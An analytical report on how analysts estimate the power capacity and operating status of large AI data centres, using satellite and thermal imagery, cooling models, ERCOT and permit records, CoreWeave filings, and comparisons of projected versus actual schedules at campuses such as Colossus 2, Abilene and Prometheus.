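Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the American grid to run out of spare generating capacity by 2027, and on-site plants to power well over half of new US data centres from 2028. They argue that on-site power is faster, and more certain because utilities often postpone connections without penalty. But their forecast starts from SemiAnalysis's figure of 21 GW of new US capacity in 2026, which is probably several gigawatts too high. Project Jupiter weakens the argument about certainty, since its developers depend on a state environment department, a land office and FERC instead of a utility.

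On-site power is most promising as a supplement to a small grid connection, in a state that grants permits quickly. ERCOT's new rules encourage this arrangement. A 1,000 MW campus with its own generation can connect if it agrees never to draw more than, say, 100 MW from the grid. ERCOT stresses that this doesn't speed up the connection, but the campus can use more power while it waits for new lines.

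Shackelford County will be a harder test, because it is meant to supply all 1.4 GW of its IT power without the grid. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that operations were about to start. Thomas had seen no generators there in satellite images earlier in the year, and he expected most of the power to arrive in 2027.

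## How do satellite images show whether a data centre is running?

Satellite images are better at showing that a data centre is unfinished than that it is running. A missing roof or cooling equipment is obvious from above, but a finished building looks almost the same whether its servers are busy or switched off. To tell the difference, analysts look for heat, water vapour or spinning fans, or for records of the site's power use.

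### What each kind of image can show

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images in which each pixel covers ten metres of ground. New images appear often, so Epoch AI uses them to work out when land was cleared and roofs were completed. To see equipment, it buys much sharper images from companies such as Airbus and Vantor. Thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces give off instead of the sunlight they reflect.

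| Image | Width of a pixel | What it can show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | Cleared land, roads, buildings and roofs | Too coarse for equipment |
| Commercial satellite | 30–50 cm | Cooling units, generators and substations; at 30 cm or better, small fans | Cost, and long gaps between images |
| Thermal satellite | 3.5 m | Warm and cold parts of a campus | Too coarse for small fans |
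| Thermal drone | Varies with height | Warm and cold sections within a bank of cooling units | Somebody has to fly it over the site |

A single recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, an American policy research group. The study's author also contributed to Epoch AI's database. Even Epoch AI had only five high-resolution images of xAI's second Memphis campus by late June 2026, about 16 months after work began there.

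The study used free and commercial images to check announcements by Khazna, which is building a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 15 October 2024 Khazna said it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete. A sharper image taken 18 days before that announcement shows unfinished foundations, and builders were still covering them with what look like concrete slabs between late May and early June. The steel wasn't nearly complete until August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the site clearly couldn't have opened by September 2025, the date the company had first promised. Khazna later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

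A data centre can resemble a warehouse from above, so Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together. Cooling units are boxes with fans on top, and backup generators are plain boxes in rows beside the building. An American substation looks like a grey slab covered with equipment and cables, but substations in China and the Gulf are often indoors. A substation next to a data centre may serve another customer.

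### Converting fans into megawatts

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs uses over 100 kW, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The equipment that removes this heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it.

Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates how much heat a unit can remove from the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. Epoch AI then applies this formula:

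IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling plant also has to remove. Epoch AI says total cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, so the overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE.

One of Epoch AI's examples is a building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. An image shows seven cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating some of the water that flows through them. Each tower has two fans 5.5 m across. The model gives the seven a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW each. A permit gives their nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which standard industry conversions turn into heat:

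144,480 gallons per minute / 3 = 48,160 cooling-tower tons

48,160 tons × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, but the conversion assumes that the water cools by a standard 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower. The permit therefore confirms only the towers' rated size, and the heat they remove in use could be quite different.

Estimating IT power from cooling capacity is much less certain. With a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2, the formula would give this building 175–210 MW of IT power, but *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI's dated record of the site, lists each building at 79 MW. The record also draws on regulatory filings and chip data, which may account for the lower figure, but it doesn't explain the difference. Google may have installed spare cooling towers or may run its towers well below their rating. The cooling capacity is 2.7 times the listed IT power, so even a nearly perfect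 estimate of cooling capacity can lead to a poor estimate of IT power.

### How far out the estimates can be

In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. For other sites, it compared the model with a less direct reference, such as the power that a known number of chips would need. The model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of those values. Epoch AI had already adjusted the model using the same reference data, and the largest error was greater before that adjustment, so errors at new sites could fall outside the published range.

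Manufacturers' data suggest that a unit's real capacity could be between half and twice the estimate, depending on operating conditions, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. For most of its IT power figures, it allows for an error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction, so a site listed at 500 MW would have between 357 and 700 MW in four cases out of five. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) rates estimates from chip counts as more reliable, but companies seldom disclose those counts.

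Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first applied its cooling-tower model to a building at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the result was 1.5 GW. But the building's fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which don't evaporate water. Evaporation absorbs a great deal of heat, so a cooling tower removes far more than dry equipment with fans of the same size. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a similar mistake at a smaller building could easily go unnoticed.

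The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, though one building can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI has to estimate their power from other evidence, such as permits. It expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

### From installed to running

Missing cooling is strong evidence that a load isn't running, because servers without cooling soon overheat. The evidence is weaker if the cooling could be out of sight, as it is at Amazon's buildings and at sites with indoor chillers. Mobile coolers can also make up part of a shortfall.

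Installed cooling sets a rough ceiling on a data centre's load, but it doesn't show that the data centre is running, because the building may still be waiting for power, servers or a tenant.

Epoch AI infers many of its opening dates from how finished a building looks. It treats the first Omaha building as operational from 8 April 2024 because the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment for about five. It dates the second to November 2024, when the cooling towers looked newly finished, but became confident about this only in April 2025. For the third, it estimates an opening date of 30 June 2026 from an image taken in May, which showed little work left to do. These dates could be months out, and none of the evidence shows that Google was using the servers.

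Some ordinary satellite images show signs that a data centre is running. Satellite sensors usually record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so the blades of a spinning fan leave coloured fringes. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses these fringes to estimate when buildings opened at a campus in Inner Mongolia, China. In March 2026 an image showed water vapour over the cooling towers of Building 1 but none over Building 4, which still had a crane above it. Epoch AI concluded that Building 4 was not yet at full capacity. By May, cars were parked outside Building 4 and some of its fans showed coloured fringes, and Epoch AI counted it as operational. Vapour is easiest to see in cold air, so its absence is weaker evidence in summer.

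The number of spinning fans matters too. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes cars at the entrances and fringes on many fans as "strong evidence" that two buildings are running. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* reports fringes on only a few of the first building's fans and continuing construction around the second. It still lists the site at 0 MW, which is sensible because crews can run a few fans as a test.

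The Federation of American Scientists study is more cautious about such signs. It gives little weight to parked cars, which show only that staff are probably present, and notes that images can't show how fast a fan is turning. Images also can't show the chips, racks or chillers inside a finished building. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that it is hard to tell from satellite images how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power they consume. The study largely accepts this, but defends the images as a way to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity.

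In the study's example, xAI's first Memphis campus, Colossus 1, Epoch AI's estimates ranged widely, from about 200 to 500 MW. The study compares this range with a published capacity of 300 MW, but that was the grid supply xAI had requested, and the site also had gas turbines. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now lists 340 MW of IT power.

### What thermal cameras add

A warm cooling unit shows that a site is using power. SatVu, a company that sells thermal satellite images, published an image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, that shows some chillers and transformers warm and others cold (SatVu, 2025). The company launched a second satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its monitoring works "regardless of weather", but clouds block the heat radiation that its cameras detect.

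Most of the published thermal checks of data centres come from drones. SynMax, which made the satellite forecasts of delays described earlier, sells a drone flight with analysis for $1,000, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise what satellites miss. Its flights have found data halls starting both earlier and later than the dates IIR Energy lists. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* (2026) reports that a hall in Red Oak, Texas, was running in January 2026, although it was not due to start until the end of February. SynMax's *Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live* (2026) reports another early start, in July.

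DataOne is building a campus for Nebius in Vineland, New Jersey. IIR Energy listed the first 50 MW building there as operational from 31 October 2025. SynMax's *Still Cold* (2026) reports that the building looked complete in images from 9 March and 3 June 2026, but its cooling equipment was cold both times. IIR Energy also listed a second building as operational, but it had an unfinished roof and no cooling equipment.

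SemiAnalysis based its December estimate of 25 MW at this campus on the visible chillers. If SynMax is right, the building was using little or no power six months later. SynMax calls its finding "definitive", which is too strong because Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* describes unpermitted generators operating at the same campus. The generators could have been supplying construction work, or a load too small for SynMax to detect, but some equipment there was evidently using power. SynMax also says that a 50 MW data centre gives off 50–170 MW of heat. The upper figure would require a PUE of 3.4, but even an inefficient site should be nearer 1.4.

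A cold thermal reading suggests that a hall is idle only if the camera can see the equipment that would be warm when the hall is running. In August 2026 SynMax flew over two halls at Microsoft's Fairwater campus, which Microsoft had declared fully operational in June. According to SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026), parts of one hall's cooling array were warm, which suggested a partial load. The other hall gave no strong signal, which SynMax attributed to its cooling units being on the sides of the building, where an overhead camera can't read them. For that hall, SynMax relied on Microsoft's announcement instead. The midday sun also made the comparison harder by warming roofs and idle equipment.

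A warm reading can also mislead. Around early December 2025, SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reported heat from all the cooling modules at Abilene's first two buildings. It declared both buildings fully operational and treated the heat as proof that AI workloads were running. Epoch AI dates the second building's full operation a few weeks later. The two accounts are compatible, because a building at partial load can warm all its cooling units. Engineers also use electric heaters to test cooling systems before the servers arrive, and SynMax expected the first heat from the next two buildings to come from tests.

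Thermal cameras can also show whether on-site generators are running. Colossus 1 had 35 gas turbines in the spring of 2025, and local officials said that xAI was using only 15. An ordinary photograph could confirm that there were 35 turbines, but not how many were in use. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), which opposed the turbines, reported that thermal images showed nearly all of them running. Gas Outlook puts the number running at 33.

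### Musk's gigawatt claim for Colossus 2

On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk posted that xAI's second Memphis campus, Colossus 2, was operational and the world's first gigawatt training cluster. xAI had advertised 550,000 Blackwell GPUs for it. Epoch AI replied two days later that the site didn't have enough cooling to run that many at full power, even in winter, when cold air makes cooling easier. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, which 3DTested reposted, reported that the site had 350 MW of cooling capacity and that Epoch AI expected it to reach 1 GW in May.

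Running 550,000 Blackwell or Blackwell Ultra GPUs at NVIDIA's maximum power ratings would take 1.15–1.34 GW of IT power, after applying the 1.74 factor for servers and networking. The visible cooling could handle less than a third of that. Musk's 1 GW figure is easier to defend if he meant facility power, because at a peak PUE of 1.4 it would include only 714 MW of IT power. Even then, actual cooling capacity would have to be twice the estimate, which is the largest error Epoch AI considers possible and larger than any it has found in practice.

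Estimates of the campus's first cooling equipment also agreed closely. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers on 22 August 2025, with roughly 200 MW of capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counted 121 on 8 September and estimated the same capacity.

SpaceX, which now owns the campus, later disclosed its size in stages in an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI has matched these stages to its images:

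| Date | Construction visible | GPUs in use | Server power | Epoch AI's IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | Batteries and gas turbines look ready | 110,000 | 210 MW | 239 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | First array of dry condensers almost complete | 110,000 | 210 MW | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | First array running, second about half built | 220,000 | 430 MW | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW of IT power | At least 440,000 | About 830 MW | 946 MW |

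The GPU and server-power figures are running totals of the stages in the filing. Epoch AI inferred the dates by comparing the filing with what it could see, so the filing doesn't independently confirm those dates. If the matching is right, xAI had 239 MW of IT power available when Musk made his claim, about a third of what a gigawatt of facility power would support. That was well below the 350 MW limit set by the cooling. The filing's June total of 440,000 GPUs is a minimum, but it is short of 550,000.

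The June figures help test the cooling model. Epoch AI calculated IT power of 946 MW by taking the server power in the filing and adding 14% for networking and other equipment. The visible cooling suggested about 850 MW, or 90% of that. The difference is well within the model's usual error, but it means the cooling estimate, which is supposed to be an upper limit, was slightly below the reported capacity. A 10% shortfall in cooling is therefore too small to disprove a company's claim, whereas the shortfall in January was at least 50%.

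At a peak PUE of 1.4, the campus passed 1 GW of facility power between the images of 6 April and 15 June, so Epoch AI's forecast of May was about right. The previous November, Epoch AI had forecast February, which was too early.

Thermal footage shows that the campus's power plant was running at the time of the dispute. In late January a drone filmed active gas turbines at xAI's plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which had 27 turbines, according to Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* (2026). The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* puts the plant's capacity at nearly 500 MW. The plant could have supplied the 239 MW of IT power that Epoch AI lists for January, but the campus would have needed at least another 500 MW from the grid or other generators to reach a gigawatt of facility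 power.

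## What do utility records, permits and company filings add?

Utility records, permits and company filings give figures that images can't, such as how much power a campus is allowed to draw, when its owner expects to need it and occasionally how much it has used. Most of these documents record plans or permissions. The few that record measured use tend to give a total for a region or a company, so working out what is running at one campus usually takes several documents.

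### Dockets and service agreements

When a utility asks a regulator to approve a power line or a supply contract, the regulator opens a docket, a case file that is usually public. The file may give the customer's expected load for each year. Vantage's plan for Port Washington, for example, shows about 310 MW in 2027 and 1.3 GW from 2028. Such a schedule is the best starting point for measuring delays because it gives a date for each part of the campus.

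Some dockets involve data centres that want to use a power plant that already serves other customers. CyrusOne, a data centre developer, needed permission from the Texas utility commission for a 760 MW campus beside a gas plant because the campus would take much of the plant's output. McEntush reports that the commission agreed in May 2026, provided that the campus can cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT. The commission set the same condition for two Crusoe data centres beside a wind farm. These approvals are good evidence of who is developing each site and what the regulator will allow, but they don't show that construction has started. ERCOT can also interrupt the 760 MW supply to the CyrusOne campus.

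Regulators can also reject a filed agreement. Amazon bought a campus next to a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but federal regulators rejected the plant owner's plan to send the campus more power directly. Amazon now pays for delivery like any other customer. A signed and approved service agreement is stronger evidence than a filed one, especially where the customer must pay for power it doesn't use, as in AEP Ohio's territory.

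Dockets sometimes contradict what a company tells its investors. In June 2026, Oracle still expected to deliver Project Jupiter, its New Mexico campus, in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues found sworn statements in the federal pipeline docket that the gas line had no viable alternative route, which ruled out the original date of August 2026. They estimated that power would not arrive until 2029, based mostly on their judgement of how long the review would take. SemiAnalysis has since moved that estimate earlier.

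### Approved and observed load in Texas

ERCOT publishes figures for the large loads it has approved to energise and the power it has seen them use, which come close to measuring energised capacity. The figures cover customers with a peak demand of at least 75 MW at a single site, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025). They leave out smaller data centres but include other large customers, such as cryptocurrency mines.

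| Month | Approved to energise | Observed in use | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7,502 MW | 4,126 MW | 55% |
| March 2026 | 9,042 MW | 3,883 MW | 43% |
| April 2026 | About 9,100 MW | About 5,900 MW | 65% |

The October figures come from ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview September 2025* (2025). The March figures come from lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an anonymous compilation of ERCOT's slides. The April figures come from the report that Data Center Frontier summarised, with the two approved categories added together.

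The April figure for observed use is 2 GW higher than the March figure, but the two probably measure different things. For October, ERCOT added up each load's highest consumption during the month. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) defines "observed energized" load by the highest consumption each customer has *ever* reached. A mine that once drew 300 MW but now draws 50 MW would add 300 MW to the all-time total and 50 MW to the monthly one. The March figure looks like a monthly total, although lli-radar doesn't specify this.

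If it is, observed use fell by 6% between October and March while approved capacity rose by 21%, or 1.5 GW. Operators may still have been installing computers at new sites, some mines may have cut back, and cooling takes less power in March than in a warm October.

Neither total shows how much power the loads drew at the same time, because each adds up peaks that may have occurred at different hours. Observed use can also be lower than energised capacity, since a working campus seldom uses all the power available to it. In April 2026 the energised capacity of large loads on ERCOT's grid was probably between the 5.9 GW that customers had drawn at one time or another and the 9.1 GW they had permission to draw. Even the upper figure is only about 2% of the queue.

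Under ERCOT's definitions, the largest group in the queue, the 321 GW with "no studies submitted", also includes the unapproved part of requests whose studies ERCOT has reviewed. If ERCOT approved 400 MW of a 1,000 MW request, the other 600 MW would go into this group until someone found a way to connect it or the customer cancelled. The group therefore includes parts of some serious projects, so not all of it is phantom demand.

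### Air permits and emissions reports

Applications for air permits list generators and often include other details about the campus. Epoch AI has found blueprints, addresses, owners' names and the number of planned buildings in them. But the generating capacity on a permit can be far above or below the power the campus needs.

Crusoe's permit for Abilene covers 360 MW of turbines. Eight buildings at 147 MW each would need 1,176 MW, so estimating the campus's size from the permit would give less than a third of the correct figure. Crusoe left out diesel generators, so a list of backup equipment wouldn't correct the estimate. In Shackelford County, the permit would lead to an overestimate. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports a new permit for 620 gas engines totalling 2,582 MW. That is about 30% more than Epoch AI's estimate of 2 GW of facility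 power for the campus, because a site without a grid supply needs spare engines.

The Shackelford permit also replaced an earlier one for 210 engines and 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needed. Texas issued the new permit in November 2026, when construction was well under way, so anyone relying on the first permit until then would have missed most of the planned power plant.

An application may describe equipment that nobody has bought. For one of the two plants first proposed at Project Jupiter, the developers listed 34 turbines from two manufacturers, with the mix "depending on availability for purchase".

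Reports of an approval can also be ambiguous. In September 2026, within days of Governor Abbott's instruction to hold back data centre permits, Texas regulators mailed preliminary approvals for three gas plants meant to supply data centres, according to two campaign groups cited by Kern. Abbott's press secretary said no permits had been approved. Both can be true, because a preliminary approval is not a final permit. By late November, Cleanview counted about 26 GW of permitted on-site gas plants for data centres in Texas. In mid-2026, only about 2 GW of on-site generation was operating nationwide.

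Emissions reports are better evidence of operation. Large American fossil-fuel power plants generally have to report their hourly emissions to the federal government. A turbine that runs day and night is probably supplying a load, since backup units run mainly during tests and outages. However, the requirement is aimed at generators above 25 MW that produce power for sale, so many on-site plants can fall outside it. The engines at Shackelford County, for example, average about 4 MW each. For plants like that, thermal images may remain the only public evidence of which machines are running.

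### CoreWeave's contracted and active power

Few companies publish how much of their contracted capacity is running. CoreWeave, which rents AI computing to other companies, reports its active and contracted power every quarter. CoreWeave (2026) told investors that it had over 1.7 GW of active power and over 4.6 GW of contracted power by 30 September 2026, so about 37% of its contracted power was active.

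| Date | Active power | Contracted power | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | Nearly 470 MW | 2.2 GW | 21% |
| 30 September 2025 | About 590 MW | 2.9 GW | 20% |
| 31 December 2025 | Over 850 MW | About 3.1 GW | 27% |
| 30 June 2026 | 1.5 GW | About 3.7 GW | 41% |
| 30 September 2026 | Over 1.7 GW | Over 4.6 GW | 37% |

The earlier rows come from CoreWeave's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) and *2025 Annual Report*, and from the second-quarter results it published in August (CoreWeave, 2026). The contracted total appears to include power that is already active. In the annual report, CoreWeave plans to add more than 5 GW and reach over 8 GW of active power by 2030, which fits a starting point of 3.1 GW.

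CoreWeave's active share fell in the third quarter of 2026 even though the company switched on more than 200 MW, because it also signed contracts for more than 900 MW. A low share can therefore mean that a company is signing new contracts quickly. The share doesn't measure delay, because the published totals don't include the date each contract should start supplying power.

Comparing contracted power with active power at a later date gives some idea of the wait. CoreWeave had 2.2 GW under contract in June 2025 and 1.7 GW active 15 months later. Unless CoreWeave had dropped some of those contracts, at least 0.5 GW of the June 2025 total was still not running, though some of it may not have been due yet.

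CoreWeave's forecasts are a better test of whether it was late. In August 2025 it expected more than 900 MW of active power by the end of the year, according to Alpha Spread (2025), a financial data site. It ended the year with "over 850 MW", a shortfall of about 5%. Alpha Spread's summary of the next earnings call attributes the delays to a third party that was late with powered shells, which are buildings with a power connection but an unfinished interior. Management said power availability was not the problem. That fits the construction delays at Core Scientific's Denton campus, which was preparing space for CoreWeave.

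By the end of September, CoreWeave had passed the 1.7 GW that it and SemiAnalysis had forecast for the end of 2026, and it now expects to end the year with more than 1.85 GW. That requires about 150 MW more in the fourth quarter, compared with nearly 500 MW added in the second and more than 200 MW in the third. But meeting the target wouldn't show that every campus was on schedule, because a site that opens early can offset a late one in the company-wide total.

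"Active power" is also a loose term, because CoreWeave's results announcements don't specify whether it means facility power or IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 1.7 GW of facility power would leave about 1.2 GW for computing equipment, while 1.7 GW of IT power would need about 2.4 GW in total. In MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the chief executive links active power to turning contracts into "revenue-generating cloud services". This suggests that the power is in use, but it doesn't define the term.

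CoreWeave's revenue supports the claim that most of its active power serves customers, although prices vary too much for this to be more than a rough check. Revenue was $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Active power averaged about 1.6 GW over the quarter, if it grew steadily, so CoreWeave earned about $9.2 million a year per megawatt. That is a little below Thomas's estimate of $10–12 million for an AI data centre, as one would expect if some of the power had only just come into use. If a third of the active power had been idle, CoreWeave would have had to earn almost $14 million a year per megawatt on the rest, which is above Thomas's range.

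### Six estimates for one building at Abilene

Epoch AI lists 147 MW of facility power for each building at Abilene, a figure it chose from six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some of these estimates were direct reports of power capacity, and others came from Epoch AI's models of cooling equipment and chips.

Across eight buildings, the estimates range from 1.11 GW to 1.52 GW, a difference of about 400 MW. Epoch AI's chosen value gives 1.18 GW, which is near the low end of the range, 6% above the lowest estimate and 23% below the highest.

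Figures that Crusoe, Oracle and Epoch AI have published allow a similar check, though these five calculations aren't necessarily among Epoch AI's six:

| Evidence | Calculation | Facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's figure for IT power | 103 MW × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Oracle's figure for two buildings | 200 MW / 2 × 1.4 | 140 MW |
| Crusoe's chip count | 50,000 × 1,200 W × 1.74 × 1.4 | 146 MW |
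| Announced size of the campus | 1,200 MW / 8 | 150 MW |
| Capacity of the two substations | (200 MW + 1,000 MW) / 8 | 150 MW |

All five results are within 5% of 147 MW, but they aren't independent. Two use Crusoe's own disclosures, and the first three all assume a peak PUE of 1.4. If the true peak PUE were 1.3, those three would fall to 130–136 MW. The announced size and the substation capacity don't depend on that assumption, but the developer probably planned them together, and both are round numbers.

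Oracle and Crusoe both put IT power at 100 MW or slightly more per building, and the chip count fits that figure. At that IT load, an estimate of 190 MW per building would require a peak PUE of about 1.8, which seems high for a new campus. The estimate may come from the cooling model or one of the direct reports, but Epoch AI doesn't give a separate value for each source.

Knowing more about what a building needs doesn't show how many buildings are running. Epoch AI had to use satellite images and Oracle's statements to investors to estimate that number, and its count for April 2026 was still wrong by two buildings.

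### What remains hidden

Utilities usually keep an individual customer's hourly electricity use confidential, and ERCOT publishes only combined figures for its large loads. An outsider can learn the total for large customers in Texas, but not which campuses contributed to it. Hourly records for individual campuses would settle many disputes about opening dates, because demand would rise suddenly and stay higher once a campus started operating.

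Texas officials may soon know much more about data centres than the public does. Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that Governor Abbott's August order threatened to deny grid access to data centres that failed to disclose their ownership and finances. It is not yet clear how much of this information will become public.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for any given site is often confidential. Even a perfect estimate of a building's power may therefore not show which AI company uses the building, or how much of it. Where the chips are unknown, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying at the time. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data centre that opened by the second quarter of 2025 holds NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU.

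Many sites are missing from Epoch AI's database altogether. Epoch AI estimated on 6 November 2026 that the database covered 45% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The world's total would then be about 2.2 times what the database lists, with a range of 1.3 to 3.3 times. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives the coverage in September as 44%, across 86 sites. The database has since grown to 99 sites, but its share has hardly changed because the world's capacity has grown too.

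Epoch AI bases the world total on chip sales, so the accuracy of the coverage estimate depends on how soon sold chips get power. In a separate calculation, it assumes that chips go into use about three months after their sale. If many chips wait longer in storage because their buildings have no electricity, the capacity in use is smaller than the sales-based total, and the database covers a larger share of it than estimated.

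Most of the missing capacity is probably in smaller or older sites. Epoch AI focuses on large data centres that opened in 2024 or later, and says that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity. For example, CoreWeave had over 850 MW of active power across 43 data centres at the end of 2025, an average of about 20 MW each. Its filings include small sites that a satellite survey could easily miss, but the company-wide total doesn't show how much power each site uses.

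Coverage of frontier campuses is probably much better than 45%, because gigawatt sites are hard to hide and Epoch AI looks for the largest ones first. The database is therefore more reliable for tracking the largest training sites than for estimating how much AI computing capacity is running worldwide.

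## How closely have the largest campuses kept to their schedules?

The largest campuses have mostly reached their milestones one to four months later than Epoch AI projected in November 2025. The exception is Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, which is likely to be at least eight months late. Even so, the seven campuses compared here had almost four times as much IT power in November 2026 as a year earlier.

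Epoch AI published the projections on 4 November 2025, when it opened its database. For five campuses, it gave the month when facility power would reach 1 GW, and for Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, the month when the first phase would open. The table compares those dates with the companies' promises and with the database as updated on 23 November 2026.

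| Campus | Announced by the company | Company's date | Projected in November 2025 | IT power, November 2026 | Facility power, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1 GW | About February 2026 | 1 GW in February 2026 | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |
| New Carlisle | 2.2 GW | Not given | 1 GW in January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW |
| Prometheus | 1 GW | 2026 | 1 GW in May 2026 | 471 MW | 565–659 MW |
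| Fairwater Wisconsin | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs | Early 2026 | First phase in March 2026 | 369 MW | 443 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Not given | Not given | About 1 GW in March 2026 | 636 MW | 763–890 MW |
| Abilene | 1.2 GW | March 2026 for Buildings 3 and 4 | 1 GW in July 2026 | 824 MW | 1,176 MW |
| Hyperion | 2 GW, later 5 GW | 2030 for the 2 GW | First phase in January 2028 | 0 MW | 0 MW |

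The facility figures in the last column are IT power multiplied by a peak PUE of 1.2 for New Carlisle and Fairwater Wisconsin, and 1.4 for Colossus 2. Abilene's figure is based on 147 MW per building. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta have ranges because other developers built some or all of their buildings, so either PUE could apply.

The companies' promises are hard to compare because they use different measures. Economy Middle East reported that in July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said Prometheus would be a 1 GW "supercluster", a figure that could mean facility power or IT power. Microsoft described its promised capacity in chips rather than megawatts, according to heise online's *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center"*. xAI expected to build Colossus 2 in 12 months, and land clearing began at the end of February 2025.

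Companies and reporters can call a campus "operational" when only part of it is running. According to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), Amazon's New Carlisle campus became "fully operational" in October 2025, but only seven of its 30 planned buildings were running. Those seven had 398 MW of IT power, or about 480 MW of facility power, 22% of the 2.2 GW announced.

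The dated records add up to 1,137 MW of IT power across the seven campuses in early November 2025 and 4,283 MW after the 2026 update. About 333 MW (8%) of the later total is for four buildings, two at Abilene and two at New Carlisle, whose opening Epoch AI had estimated but not confirmed. Epoch AI also finds that the IT power of the largest single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, when it was 237 MW.

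By 30 November the database's figures had risen to 1,246 MW for Colossus 2 and 676 MW for Prometheus. That gives Colossus 2 the equivalent of 1.48 million H100s, slightly more than the 1.4 million that Epoch AI had forecast for the most powerful site of 2026. The increase at Prometheus matches, in size and date, a step that Epoch AI had projected two months earlier, so the figure probably rose because that date had arrived, not because of a new observation.

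### The slip at each campus

Six of the seven campuses had a milestone due by November 2026, and all six missed the projected month.

| Campus | Milestone | Date reached | Slip | Last work visible beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | First building open | 16 April 2026 | 1 month | None, as the building looked complete in January |
| New Carlisle | 1 GW of facility power | 23 March 2026 | 2 months | Backup generators |
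| Fairwater Atlanta | All four buildings open | 14 June 2026 | 3 months | Equipment around the last building |
| Colossus 2 | 1 GW of facility power | Between 6 April and 15 June 2026 | 2–4 months | Cooling arrays |
| Abilene | 1 GW of facility power | 1 November 2026 (estimate) | 4 months | Interior work |
| Prometheus | 1 GW of facility power | January to July 2027 (projection) | 8–14 months | On-site gas plants |

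If Colossus 2 was the full four months late, the five shorter delays have a median of three months and an average of 2.8. Including Prometheus raises the median to three and a half months and the average to about four or five, depending on when it reaches 1 GW.

The slips are short partly because the projections covered milestones only two to eight months away and were made when many of the buildings were already standing. New Carlisle's slip was as long as its forecast period. A forecast made before construction began would have left much more time for delays.

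The first building at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin opened only a month late, but with less than half the expected power capacity. In late November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) described each building as using around a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power, or about 440 MW of facility power.

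The plan for the whole Wisconsin campus has changed too. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected four buildings with 3.3 GW of facility power by late 2027, though it called its estimates for the site "somewhat more speculative" than others. By May 2026, Microsoft was preparing the ground planned for the later buildings for nine smaller ones instead. Epoch AI now expects about 2.7 GW of facility power (2,263 MW of IT power) in May 2028, roughly 18% less capacity and eight months later than in its November 2025 estimate.

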